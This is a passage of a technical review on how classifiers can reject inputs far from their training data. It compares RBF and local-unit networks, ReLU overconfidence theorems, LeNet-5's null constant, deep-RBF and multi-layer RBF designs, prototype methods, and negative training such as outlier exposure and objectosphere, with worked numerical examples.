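A common variant divides the units' responses by their sum, which makes the output a weighted average of the stored weights. The output then no longer falls towards zero far from the training data. Suppose each class on the line has one unit whose width matches the class. The right-hand unit's response is then exp(−2(x − 1)²) and the left-hand unit's is exp(−2(x + 1)²).

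| Input x | Right-hand unit | Left-hand unit | Right-hand unit's share after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁷¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶ | 1, to within about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |

Both responses at x = 10 are practically zero, but the right-hand one is larger by a factor of exp(80), so its normalised share is almost 1. The last column equals the Bayes posterior for these two classes, because Bayes' rule performs the same division. Normalising the units in this way therefore produces the overconfident classifier that local units were meant to replace.

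### Fault diagnosis and the validity index network

Chemical engineers had a practical reason to want rejection by lack of data, since a plant can fail in ways that no one has recorded. Kramer (1992), in *Fault Detection & Diagnosis Using Neural Network Approaches*, describes an example from earlier work with James Leonard. It had two sensor readings, three conditions (normal operation and two faults) and 30 training examples of each condition. A standard network with sigmoid units divided the plane with straight boundaries, which tended to lie close to the edge of a class. An RBF network placed its boundaries better.

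Kramer also considered checking for novelty by summing a network's outputs. The networks learned to output 1 for the true condition and 0 for the others, so a sum far from 1 indicates too little training data. This check flagged some empty regions for the sigmoid network but tended to flag none for the RBF network.

The likely cause is a bias node, a unit with a constant output of 1, which the group's published RBF design includes. The targets for each example sum to 1, and the group set the output weights by least squares, which is linear in the targets. The sum of the outputs is therefore the least-squares fit to a constant 1. The bias node alone can fit that exactly, so the outputs sum to 1 everywhere. Far from all the centres, they equal the bias weights, which may favour one condition. An RBF network's outputs fall to zero there only if it has no bias node.

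Kramer's solution was to reject an input if none of the Gaussian units had a response above a cut-off such as 0.5. A unit's response is exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the input's distance from the unit's centre and σ is the unit's width, set to the typical distance to the nearest other centres. Two units at −1 and +1 on the line would each have a width of 2, so the rule would accept inputs between about −2.67 and +2.67. It would accept the ambiguous input x = 0, reject x = 10, and reject fewer than one familiar input in a thousand.

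The largest response depends on how close the nearest unit is, but not on how many examples the unit represents. Leonard, Kramer and Ungar (1992), in *Using radial basis functions to approximate a function and its error bounds*, presented the validity index network, which also estimates the density of the training data near each input. A patent by Kramer, Leonard and Ungar, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, describes the method in detail. It defines extrapolation as prediction in any local region with little or no training data, which is almost the same as Bottou and Vapnik's idea of lack of data.

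The patent also explains why simpler checks are inadequate. Upper and lower limits on each variable ignore correlations. If temperature and pressure always rise together, for example, a state with high temperature and low pressure can pass both limits even though nothing like it has occurred. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the training data, can contain large gaps. Distance from the centre of the data, scaled by the spread in each direction, is suitable only when the data form a single Gaussian cloud.

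To estimate density, the network first computes a value for each unit. It adds up the unit's responses to all N training examples to get an effective number of examples, n_h. It then divides by N and by the unit's volume V_h, the integral of its response over the input space:

ρ_h = n_h / (N·V_h)

At a new input, where unit h has response a_h, the estimate is

ρ(x) = Σ_h a_h·ρ_h / (1 − max(a_h) + Σ_h a_h)

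The term 1 − max(a_h) in the denominator makes the density estimate fall to 0 far from every unit, where the numerator approaches 0 and the denominator approaches 1. Without it, the formula would return the density of the nearest unit at any distance. At a unit's centre, the largest response is 1, so the term is zero and the formula is a weighted average of the units' densities. The network's confidence interval has no such term. According to the patent, far from the data it approaches the interval of the nearest unit, which may be narrow. A user who checked only the error bars could therefore trust a prediction made far from any training data.

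In one test, the training inputs came from the interval between −1 and 1. The maximum-response rule, with a cut-off of 0.5, flagged extrapolation below −1.27 and above 1.09. The density rule, with its cut-off set at the lowest density at any training input, flagged it below −1.1 and above 0.99. The density rule's limits are closer to the true interval, although the upper one is slightly too strict. Both rules depend on the number of units in the network. In a classification test, a network with 30 units followed the shape of the data better than one with fewer units.

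Other engineers replaced the round units with ellipsoids, which fit correlated sensor readings more closely. *Robust fault diagnosis of process systems using neural networks with ellipsoidal units*, a Purdue University dissertation, reports that such a network identified all the known faults of an oil-refinery cracking unit, as well as novel situations.

### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

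The early engineering work showed that local units could flag missing data, but didn't settle whether ordinary networks could learn to do the same. Hein and colleagues' theorem about scaled inputs, proved in four steps, shows that ReLU networks cannot learn to do this across an unbounded input space, apart from exceptional cases.

1. A ReLU unit outputs either zero or its weighted sum. In any region where the same units are active, every layer computes weighted sums plus constants, and so does the whole network. The score for class k there is v_k·x + a_k, where v_k is a list of weights and a_k is a constant. There are finitely many such regions, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it.
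2. Multiply an input x by a growing number t, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because the region would then not be convex. With finitely many regions to pass through, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
3. From that point on, the score for class k is t(v_k·x) + a_k, a straight line in t. If no two classes have identical weights in the region, one class has the steepest line for almost every direction of x. Its lead over each of the others grows without limit.
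4. The softmax confidence is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes), so it approaches 1. With ten classes, a lead of 6.8 over each of the other nine is enough for 99 percent.

The result also covers convolutions, residual connections, leaky ReLU units, and average and max pooling. It does not cover transformers, because their attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would give two classes identical weights in such a region.

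Adjusting the softmax after training does not prevent this overconfidence. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment, divides every score by a constant T. The top score's lead over the others still grows without limit as the input moves away from the training data, though the input must go about T times as far to produce the same lead. Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold also fails, because the network's confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1.

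### Why RBF networks become uncertain

The second theorem concerns RBF networks of the form given above, without a bias. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest centre, and let α be the largest sum, over all the centres, of the absolute differences between any two classes' weights. In the difference between two classes' scores, each weight difference is multiplied by an exponential of at most exp(−γr²), so no two scores can differ by more than α·exp(−γr²).

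The softmax probability of class k is 1 divided by the sum of exp(f_j − f_k) over all K classes. If no two scores differ by more than log(1 + Kε), where ε is a chosen tolerance and log is the natural logarithm, each term in that sum lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε. The probability is then at most (1 + Kε)/K, which is 1/K + ε. It is also at least 1/(K(1 + Kε)), which is no lower than 1/K − ε. The scores are close enough for this when

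r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(α / log(1 + Kε))

For example, take γ = 1, K = 10, α = 20 and ε = 0.01. Then log(1.1) is 0.0953, 20 divided by 0.0953 is about 210, and log(210) is about 5.35. The square root is about 2.3, so for any input more than about 2.3 from every centre, each class has a probability between 9 and 11 percent. Making the weights ten times larger raises the distance only to about 2.8, because α appears inside a logarithm.

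A confidence threshold rejects an input when the output is nearly uniform, as it should, but ambiguity can produce the same output. To distinguish rejection for lack of data from rejection for ambiguity, a system must use the scores before softmax or, as Kramer did, the responses of the units.

### Images have a limited range

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem about ReLU networks does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. But when they scaled up noise and clipped it back to valid pixel values, the networks still made confident errors, on colour images as well as on MNIST. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9 percent confidence was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for a network trained on house numbers. After clipping, both networks still assigned more than 95 percent confidence to 99.9 percent of the images. Scaling by 28.1 and then clipping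 sets about 96 percent of the colour values to the maximum, so the typical image in that test was almost entirely white.

The guarantee for RBF networks has the same limitation. If a unit's response to a 28-by-28 digit image again falls to 0.5 at a distance of 10, γ is about 0.007 and, with the other numbers as above, the guarantee begins at a distance of about 27.8. Two valid images of this size can be at most 28 apart, and only if one is the exact negative of the other. No valid image can therefore be 27.8 from every digit in a varied training set, so the theorem covers no valid images. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the network may still be uncertain on many of them, but that has to be tested.

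A designer can make the guarantee useful by narrowing the units, though this may reject more genuine digits. A blank image is at a distance of about 9 from a typical digit, and the guarantee covers it only if each unit's response falls to 0.5 within a distance of about 3.2.

### The cost in missed inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues make this objection in terms of precision and recall. A unit's precision is the share of the inputs it responds to that belong to its class, and its recall is the share of the class that it responds to. Linear units respond to everything in a certain direction, so they have high recall but may respond strongly to unfamiliar inputs. RBF units have high precision because they respond only near one point, but they miss valid inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute these misses to a lack of invariance, since almost any significant transformation of an image changes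 an RBF unit's response, even if the class stays the same.

Pixel distance can put a handwritten 1 closer to a blank image than to a shifted copy of itself. Suppose the 1 is a vertical stroke of fully inked pixels, 2 wide and 20 tall. A blank image differs from it in 40 pixels, so the distance between them is √40, or about 6.3. A copy moved sideways by two pixels no longer overlaps the original, so it differs in 80 pixels and the distance is about 8.9. A unit centred on the original therefore responds more strongly to the blank image than to the shifted 1, whatever the unit's width.

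Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow RBF network on MNIST digits with small changes chosen to cause errors. The network misclassified 55.4 percent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 percent, against 97.6 percent for a maxout network. Its confidence could be that low only because its outputs, unlike softmax probabilities, need not sum to one. The researchers also tried to train deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every model with enough suppression to resist such changes had a high error rate even on its own training set. Those error rates are evidence about the training methods of 2014 as well as about RBF units.

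One response is to store more centres, including shifted copies of each example. Covering shifts of up to two pixels in each direction requires 25 copies, and combining them with five angles and three stroke widths requires 375. For MNIST's 60,000 training digits, that makes 22.5 million centres. Computing time was already a concern in the 1990s, when LeCun and colleagues measured about two seconds per digit for the local linear classifier and 0.03 seconds for LeNet 4 alone.

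Simard's tangent distance instead changes how distance is measured. Small shifts, rotations and changes of thickness move an image along a curved surface in pixel space. The method approximates that surface with a flat plane around each image and measures the distance between planes, so small distortions add little to it. In the MNIST comparison, it reduced kNN's error rate from 2.4 to 1.1 percent and the share of declined digits from 8.1 to 1.9 percent. The poor recall of kNN on pixels was therefore largely due to pixel distance, and a better distance can improve it while keeping the classifier local.

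However, someone has to specify the harmless distortions by hand, which is much harder for photographs of animals than for digits. Measuring distance between LeNet 4's features avoids that work, and kNN on those features had the same error rate as tangent distance and declined slightly fewer digits. An RBF network built on the features would have the second theorem's guarantee only for distances between feature vectors, not between images, because LeNet 4 is not local and may give a null image nearly the same 50 values as a digit.

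## Local classifiers built into deep networks

LeNet-5, the successor to LeNet 4, appeared in 1998 with local units on top of learned features. Its convolutional layers turn an image into 84 feature values, and its output layer has one RBF unit per class. Each unit computes a squared distance,

d_k(x) = ‖f(x) − w_k‖²

where f(x) is the list of features and w_k is the centre stored for class k. The network picks the class with the smallest distance. Learned features made the combination far more accurate than local units on raw pixels. LeNet-5 misread 0.95 percent of MNIST digits, while a shallow RBF network with 1,000 Gaussian units misread 3.6 percent.

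LeNet-5 uses hand-chosen centres. Each is a stylised 7-by-12 picture of its character, with all 84 pixels set to +1 or −1. Characters that look alike, such as the letter O and zero, have similar centres, so a later stage can use the surrounding text to choose between them. The designers also wanted the network to reject marks that are not characters, and a distance unit indicates a good match only near its centre. If an image left all 84 features at zero, for example, its squared distance from every centre would be 84.

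### The constant that acts as a null class

The simplest way to train such a network is to minimise the distance from each example to the centre of its own class. This fails if the centres can move too. Training can then reduce every distance to zero by making all the centres identical and the features constant, an extreme case of feature collapse. LeNet-5's designers avoided this either by fixing the centres or by using a loss in which the classes compete:

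loss = d_y + log(exp(−λ) + Σ_j exp(−d_j))

Here y is the correct class and λ is a positive constant. As Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) show in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, this is the negative logarithm of a probability in a model with one extra class:

p_k = exp(−d_k) / (exp(−λ) + Σ_j exp(−d_j))

p_null = exp(−λ) / (exp(−λ) + Σ_j exp(−d_j))

The table gives these probabilities for two classes and λ = 4.

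| Squared distances | Nearer class, no constant | Nearer class, with constant | Null class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 9 and 12 | 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

The two rows are indistinguishable without the constant, because the distances differ by 3 in both. Adding the constant gives the null class the highest probability whenever the smallest distance exceeds λ, so λ is a rejection threshold.

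Without the constant, in fact, the distance units are equivalent to an ordinary linear layer. Expanding the square gives

−‖f − w_k‖² = −‖f‖² + 2w_k·f − ‖w_k‖²

The term ‖f‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a bias, which can produce extremely confident predictions far from the data.

Goodfellow and colleagues call an extra constant output the traditional defence against rubbish inputs. It suits distance units because their scores, −d_k, fall as the features move away from the centres, until the constant is the highest score and the input is rejected. A linear layer's top score usually rises as the features move away. In the example of two classes on a line, the network with logits 4x and −4x has a top logit of 40 at x = 10, so adding a constant logit of −4, or even +4, would make no difference.

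The constant also makes the network learn to place examples close to their own centres, because the loss is low only if the distance to the correct centre is well below λ. Without the constant, adding 100 to every distance would leave the loss unchanged.

### Why softmax replaced distance outputs

Habib Zadeh and colleagues report that Simard, Steinkraus and Platt replaced the distance outputs with a softmax layer in 2003, which made training faster and slightly improved accuracy. Linear output layers then became standard. MNIST contains only digits, so accuracy on it did not measure whether a classifier could reject anything else.

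LeNet-5 was also difficult to train. Gradient descent adjusts each weight using the gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight affects the loss. LeNet-5's feature units had S-shaped response curves, whose flat ends give gradients close to zero. The designers scaled the curve so that the target values of +1 and −1 fell where it bends most, away from the flat ends. Habib Zadeh and colleagues argue that such adjustments suited MNIST and made the network hard to reuse on other data.

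### The deep-RBF network

Habib Zadeh and colleagues removed the S-shaped units and used a more general distance:

d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀ f(x) + b_k‖_p^p

Each class k has its own learned matrix A_k and vector b_k, so classes can have regions of different shapes. The formula adds up squares when p = 2 and absolute values when p = 1. LeNet-5 is the special case in which p = 2 and A_k leaves the features unchanged.

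They took their loss from metric learning, a field that trains distance measures to be small for similar items and large for dissimilar ones:

loss = d_y + Σ_{j≠y} max(0, λ − d_j)

The correct class always adds its full distance to the loss, while a wrong class adds only the amount by which its distance falls short of λ. With λ = 4, a correct class at distance 3 and two wrong classes at distances 1 and 12 give a loss of 3 + (4 − 1) + 0 = 6. In LeNet-5's loss, the pull towards the correct centre weakens once an example is close. At a distance of 1 from that centre, with λ = 4 and every other class far away, the pull is about a twentieth as strong as in the new loss.

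After training, the network rejects an input if its smallest distance exceeds a threshold T. On a toy problem with two input variables and three classes, this rule rejected large empty regions as well as the areas between classes. An ordinary network with a softmax threshold of 0.9 rejected only the areas between classes.

For MNIST, an ordinary network and several deep-RBF networks had the same convolutional layers, which produced ten features. The table shows accuracy without rejection, with the deep-RBF networks using p = 1 and the new loss.

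| Output layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 99.06% |
| Distance on all ten features, unweighted | 98.39% |
| Distance after reducing the features to five numbers | 99.18% |
| Distance after reducing them to two numbers | 99.22% |
| Distance after reducing them to one number | 99.21% |

The best of these deep-RBF networks made 78 errors on 10,000 digits, while the ordinary network made 94. The difference could easily be due to chance, especially since the researchers tried 24 combinations of distance and loss. Still, the result shows that distance outputs need not reduce accuracy on digits.

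The most accurate versions, however, are only partly local. When A_k reduces ten features to two numbers, the distance ignores eight directions in feature space. A feature vector can move any distance in those directions without getting farther from the class, so the accepted region is an unbounded cylinder instead of a ball. The unweighted distance gives a bounded region but was less accurate than the ordinary network.

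Rejection also discards some real digits that the classifier reads correctly. Habib Zadeh and colleagues lowered T until overall accuracy, with rejected digits counted as errors, fell from 99.22 percent to 98 or 95 percent. These thresholds reject about 120 or 420 correctly read digits in every 10,000, respectively. Their rejection experiments mostly used images altered to cause errors. They did not measure how many ordinary null inputs the thresholds would reject, and left tests on null examples to later work.

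A single distance threshold suits all classes only if their examples spread about equally far from their centres. Suppose genuine examples of one class have squared distances of up to 1 from their centre, and those of another have squared distances of up to 9. A threshold of 9 then accepts inputs up to three times as far from the first centre as any of its own examples. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, studied this problem in classifiers that store a few typical examples, called prototypes, and give each input the class of the nearest one. Using a separate threshold for each prototype helped simple models more than flexible ones. Their comparison measured accuracy on the accepted inputs at different rejection rates, so it mainly concerns errors among known classes. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also considered separate thresholds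 but found that a single threshold was enough in their experiments.

### Local units in every layer

LeNet-5 and the deep-RBF network are local only in their output layers. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the layers below may map a null input into an accepted region. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, avoid this by making every layer local. Each layer measures the distance from its input h to a set of centres and combines the responses:

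s_c = exp(−β_c‖h − c_c‖²)

φ = Σ_c a_c·s_c

Here c_c is a centre, β_c is the unit's inverse width (a larger value means a narrower unit), and a_c is a learned list of weights. The next layer takes φ as its input. The final layer has one unit per class, whose response is the confidence in that class. Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so all the confidences can be near zero at once.

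Wurzberger and Schwenker had already trained a similar stack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2024, without studying rejection. Khanna and colleagues tested that design and found that it had lost the shallow network's ability to reject. Training had placed centres near all the classes except one. Examples of the remaining class were far from every centre, so each layer mapped them to roughly the zero vector, and a unit near the end of the network, with its centre at zero, recognised them. The network classified the training examples correctly, but it also mapped inputs far from all the data to zero vectors, so it confidently assigned them to that class.

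The two classes on a line show how this happens. Suppose the first layer has a single unit, centred on the left-hand class at −1, with response exp(−2(x + 1)²). The final layer takes this response as its input and has one unit centred at 1 for the left-hand class and another centred at 0 for the right-hand class.

| Input x | First-layer response | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | left |
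| 1 | 0.0003 | right |
| 10 | practically 0 | right |
| −10 | practically 0 | right |

The network classifies both class centres correctly. But it also assigns x = −10, which is on the far left, to the right-hand class with almost complete confidence.

### The depression mechanism

To prevent this, Khanna and colleagues added a number that records how close an input has been to the centres in the layers so far. They call it the depression, although a low value is the sign of an unfamiliar input. It starts at 1, and layer ℓ updates it as follows:

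dep_ℓ = max(s_c) × min(1.05·dep_{ℓ−1}, 1)

Each layer also multiplies its responses by min(1.05·dep_{ℓ−1}, 1), and the final layer does the same to the class confidences. If an input is far from every centre in one layer, that layer's depression falls almost to zero and all later responses shrink with it. This prevents a final unit centred at zero from turning a zero vector into a confident answer.

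With only the unit at −1, the response at x = 1 is now 0.0003, so the network cannot classify the right-hand training examples with confidence, and training has to place a centre near them. With a matching unit at +1, the largest response at x = 10 is about 4 × 10⁻⁷¹, and both class confidences are practically zero.

The factor of 1.05 lets a familiar input recover from a slightly weaker match in one layer. If the largest response is 0.9 in the first layer and 1 in the next two, the depression goes from 0.9 to 0.945 to 0.992, and the final layer applies no reduction. An input that starts at 10⁻⁷¹ cannot recover in a few layers.

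The first version of the mechanism still failed because training produced at least one extremely wide unit in each layer. A wide unit responds strongly almost everywhere, so the depression stayed near 1 for unfamiliar inputs too. Khanna and colleagues therefore multiplied each unit's response by its inverse width, much as a Gaussian density has a lower peak when it is wider. This made training unstable, so they instead multiplied by the ratio of the current inverse width to its starting value.

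Suppose a unit at +1 on the line starts with β = 2 and training reduces β to 0.002. At x = 10, its response without the penalty would be exp(−0.162), or 0.85. The penalty multiplies this by 0.001, so the wide unit can no longer keep the depression high.

The first layer measures distance in the original input space, so the final confidences approach zero for any input far enough from all of that layer's centres. Hein and colleagues proved a similar property for shallow RBF networks, and the same limitation for images applies here.

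### Results on digits and with more layers

Khanna and colleagues trained a network with four RBF layers directly on MNIST pixels, and it classified more than 97.5 percent of the test digits correctly. They then tested it on two sets of null inputs: clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST and cursive Japanese characters from KMNIST. The AUROC was 0.95 for both, and the FPR95 was 32 percent for the clothing and 35 percent for the characters.

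The ordinary network that Hein and colleagues tested did better on the same clothing set, with an AUROC of 0.972 and an FPR95 of 12.1 percent. The two networks differ in more than their type of unit, so the comparison is not controlled. Even so, the network with local units in every layer showed no advantage on this test, which is one of the easiest standard ones.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of layers and the lack of convolutions. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter across the whole image, so they can detect a stroke wherever it appears. An RBF unit in the first layer cannot do this, because it compares the whole image with one stored pattern.

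For photographs, the researchers therefore put the RBF layers on top of a large pretrained network as its head, the final layers that turn features into class scores. They tested heads of one to four layers on features from CLIP, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. The AUROC rose slightly as they added RBF layers and fell as they added ReLU layers. Khanna and colleagues suggest that ordinary layers can map null inputs onto known classes even when the pretrained features separate them. The RBF head always beat softmax confidence across their benchmarks, though some simpler distance scores matched or beat it.

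### Why local units are hard to train

A local unit is useful for rejection because its response is nearly zero far from its centre, but the slope of the response is also nearly zero there, which makes the unit hard to train. For β = 2, the slope at distance r from the centre is 4r·exp(−2r²) in size, which is about 1.2 at a distance of 0.5 but about 0.0000002 at a distance of 3. Gradient descent can barely move a centre that starts that far from the data. A linear unit can learn from any example because a weighted sum has the same slope everywhere.

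A good starting position reduces this problem. Khanna and colleagues set the centres in every layer by running k-means, which groups nearby points into clusters, on the first batch of training examples. They set the initial widths from the distances between examples and centres. Habib Zadeh and colleagues train on the distances themselves instead of their exponentials, so the pull on a distant example does not fade in the output layer.

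Depth causes a separate difficulty because the depression mechanism multiplies values that are mostly between 0 and 1, so both the signal and its gradient can shrink at every layer. If the largest response in each layer were 0.5, the product (ignoring the recovery factor) would be about 0.06 after four layers and about one millionth after twenty. Khanna and colleagues therefore limited their networks to four or five layers. They regard vanishing gradients and the lack of convolutions as the main obstacles to using the design on its own for larger datasets.

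In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained deep RBF models with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights from small batches of examples, but the models failed to fit their own training sets. They saw a conflict between ease of training and sensible behaviour far from the data, because designers had made ReLU and maxout units nearly linear to help gradients pass through them. They hoped that better optimisation methods would remove the conflict. The network that Khanna and colleagues trained on MNIST fit more than 99.5 percent of its training digits, so the earlier failure is not inevitable on a small problem.

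### Local units and prototypes in 2026

Recent designs mostly leave the feature layers unchanged and build locality into the output layer or the training loss. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) uses a Kolmogorov-Arnold network as the head of a frozen pretrained network. Such a network has a trainable curve on each connection instead of a single weight. In the RBF version, each curve is a sum of Gaussian bumps with evenly spaced centres.

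These bumps are less local than the units of a classical RBF network, because each one responds to a single feature. An unusual combination of features can still produce strong responses if each value is common on its own, just as a state with high temperature and low pressure can pass separate limits on each variable.

Udayangani and colleagues study continual learning, in which new classes arrive in batches and the system keeps no examples of the old ones. The system has to recognise all the classes so far and reject inputs from classes that have not arrived yet. They found that an RBF head with equal widths separated null inputs from older classes less well than from recent ones. They therefore gave the older classes narrower bumps. The system estimates which batch each input most resembles and uses the width for that batch.

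The table shows results on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, when the species arrive in five batches.

| Head | Accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 73.9% | 66.2% |
| RBF, standard width | 81.6% | 59.7% |
| RBF, half width throughout | 80.8% | 57.9% |
| RBF, quarter width throughout | 77.3% | 57.9% |
| RBF, from half width for the oldest batch to standard for the newest | 80.9% | 52.1% |

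Narrowing every bump to a quarter of the standard width reduced accuracy by about four percentage points and barely improved rejection. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same trade-off between precision and recall for RBF units. Varying the width by batch worked better, but the system still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar birds. The gain was smaller on ImageNet-R, where each class includes cartoons, sketches and origami, so narrow bumps are more likely to miss images that belong to the class.

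Learning the widths from data did not help. Averaged over the CUB-200 experiments, FPR95 was 64.7 percent with trainable widths and 63.5 percent with fixed equal widths. Khanna and colleagues had also found that training produced unsuitable widths unless they added a penalty. In both cases the loss measured performance only on known classes, so training did not directly optimize the widths for rejection.

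Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, let the number of centres, or prototypes, change during training, so that a class with a varied appearance can have more than a uniform one. Their method splits a prototype in two when the examples around it are much more spread out than is usual for that class. It later removes prototypes that are too close to those of another class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the total rose to 726 and then fell to 168. The prototypes are used only during training, to shape the features. To reject inputs, the method uses a separate distance score on those features.

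Across five sets of null images that differ clearly from CIFAR-100, the method had an average FPR95 of 25.3 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for a similar method with a fixed number of prototypes and 83.6 percent for softmax confidence. But the result depended heavily on how spread out a group had to be before its prototype split. The chosen threshold was 2.0 times the class average. At 1.9 the FPR95 was 36.7 percent and at 2.1 it was 38.6 percent, both worse than with a fixed number of prototypes. The method did worse than softmax confidence when the null set was CIFAR-10, whose everyday objects and animals are closer to the training classes. It accepted 90.0 percent of the null images and had an AUROC of 0.68, against 88.1 percent and 0.76 for softmax confidence.

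## The case for teaching the network what to reject

An ordinary network's training set contains no null inputs, so training doesn't penalize the network for labeling them confidently. Supporters of negative training therefore keep the network and add null examples for it to reject. This avoids the difficulty of training local units and works with almost any network design. Bromley and Denker (1993) applied the idea to a digit reader in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, and LeCun and colleagues recommended it for stray pieces of ink.

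Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, credits the method to Linden and Kindermann and explains why it might work. Each sigmoid unit divides the input space with a flat boundary. A network can combine several boundaries into a closed region around a class, but training on the known classes alone doesn't require this. It puts the boundaries between the classes and leaves each region open on its far side. Vasconcelos demonstrated this with two classes of points in a plane, where the accepted regions ran to the edges of the plot. Adding negative points around the classes and retraining closed the regions.

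### Random patterns as null examples

Surrounding a class with points is harder for images, which have hundreds of dimensions, than it is in a plane. Vasconcelos tested the method with a network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, using random black-and-white patterns as the null examples. The test set had 2,000 other digits and 7,800 handwritten letters. The network accepted an input only if its highest output exceeded all the others by a set margin.

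| Margin | Ordinary network, digits read correctly | Ordinary network, letters rejected | Negative training, digits read correctly | Negative training, letters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 89.4% | 17% | 87.2% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 88.2% | 25% | 86.2% | 36% |
| 0.35 | 84.4% | 32% | 80.3% | 48% |
| 0.45 | 80.8% | 46% | 79.4% | 56% |
| 0.55 | 81.3% | 48% | 80.2% | 53% |
| 0.65 | 72.9% | 64% | 78.4% | 60% |

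Comparing the two networks at settings where they read about the same share of digits is fairer than comparing them at the same margin, which can be stricter for one network than for the other. The ordinary network read 80.8 percent of the digits at a margin of 0.45 and rejected 46 percent of the letters. The network with negative training read 80.2 percent at a margin of 0.55 and rejected 53 percent. Random patterns therefore helped a little, and these were the best results Vasconcelos obtained with the method. Vasconcelos considers the results inconsistent because the benefit shrinks and then reverses as the margin grows. At a margin of 0.65, the network with negative training did reject slightly fewer letters, but it also read 5.5 percentage points more digits.

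Part of the remaining error is unavoidable. At a margin of 0.25, the ordinary network accepted 288 of the 300 letter Os as digits, and many of those are identical to zeros. Vasconcelos mainly objects that the method works only if the null examples represent the inputs the network will later have to reject, and designers seldom know what those are.

### Two targets for a null example

A designer who has null examples must also choose what the network should output for them. One option is a null class. For a null example z, the loss is then

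loss_null(z) = −log p_null(z)

which is the usual classification loss with "none of these" as the correct answer. The other option keeps the K original outputs and trains the network to give each known class the same probability:

loss_uniform(z) = −(1/K) · [log p₁(z) + … + log p_K(z)]

With ten classes, the loss for uniform targets has its minimum of 2.30 when every probability is 0.1. If one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each, the loss is 4.15. Whether the network uses uniform targets or a null class, the designer multiplies the average loss on null examples by a weight λ and adds it to the ordinary loss on known classes. A network with a null class rejects an input when that class has the highest probability, while a network with uniform targets needs a confidence threshold.

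Training with either target on a collected set of null examples is now usually called outlier exposure, a name that comes from a paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. Hein and colleagues, who developed a similar scheme at the same time, report that outlier exposure takes its null examples from large existing image datasets.

The two classes on a line show what these losses teach. Suppose the designer adds as many null examples as familiar ones and spreads them evenly between −5 and +5. Let p(x) be the density of familiar inputs and q(x) the density of null examples. The best possible null output is then

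p_null(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The table gives this value and the best possible confidence under uniform targets.

| Input x | p(x) | q(x) | Null output | Confidence with uniform targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.108 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

Without null examples, the confidence at x = 3 would be nearly 1. Both targets lower it, so negative training produces a form of rejection by lack of data, where "lack" means that familiar examples are scarce relative to null ones. Uniform targets give the same confidence at x = 0, where the classes overlap, as at x = 3, where there are hardly any familiar data. The null output is much higher at x = 3 than at x = 0, but it is still the most probable output at x = 0 because the two known classes have only 0.26 each.

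At x = 10, there are no examples of either kind, so the training loss does not constrain the output. The formula gives a null probability of zero there, because q is exactly zero while the Gaussian density p is tiny but positive. The designer could spread the null examples from −20 to +20 instead, but then only a quarter as many would fall near the classes. The ideal null output at x = 2 would drop from 0.65 to 0.32, and the classifier would accept inputs it previously rejected. More examples or a larger λ could offset this in one dimension, but the space to cover grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

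### Shorter feature vectors for null inputs

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, compared the two targets directly. They trace the null class to Matan and colleagues, who in 1990 added a constant to the softmax denominator, much as LeNet-5's designers later did. A modern null class replaces that constant with a score the network computes for each input. Object detectors have long used such an output, called a background class, to discard regions that contain no object of interest.

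Dhamija and colleagues argue that a null class forces the network to gather all null inputs into one region of feature space, however different they are. Their entropic open-set loss instead trains the network to assign a null input equal probability across the known classes, so the input can share features with a known class as long as those features are weak. If the output layer has no bias terms, a feature vector of zeros makes every logit zero and every class equally probable.

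Their second loss, called objectosphere, encourages this directly. Let ‖F‖ be the length of the feature vector in the last layer before the logits. For null examples, the loss adds λ‖F‖² to the uniform-target loss. For familiar examples, it adds

λ · max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²

to the ordinary loss, which penalises any feature vector shorter than a chosen length ξ. In a digit network trained without null examples, feature vectors had an average length of 95 for digits and 32 for handwritten Devanagari characters. With uniform targets the averages were 50 and 1.5, and with the objectosphere loss they were 77 and 2.2. The training nulls were handwritten letters, so the effect extended to a script that the network had never seen.

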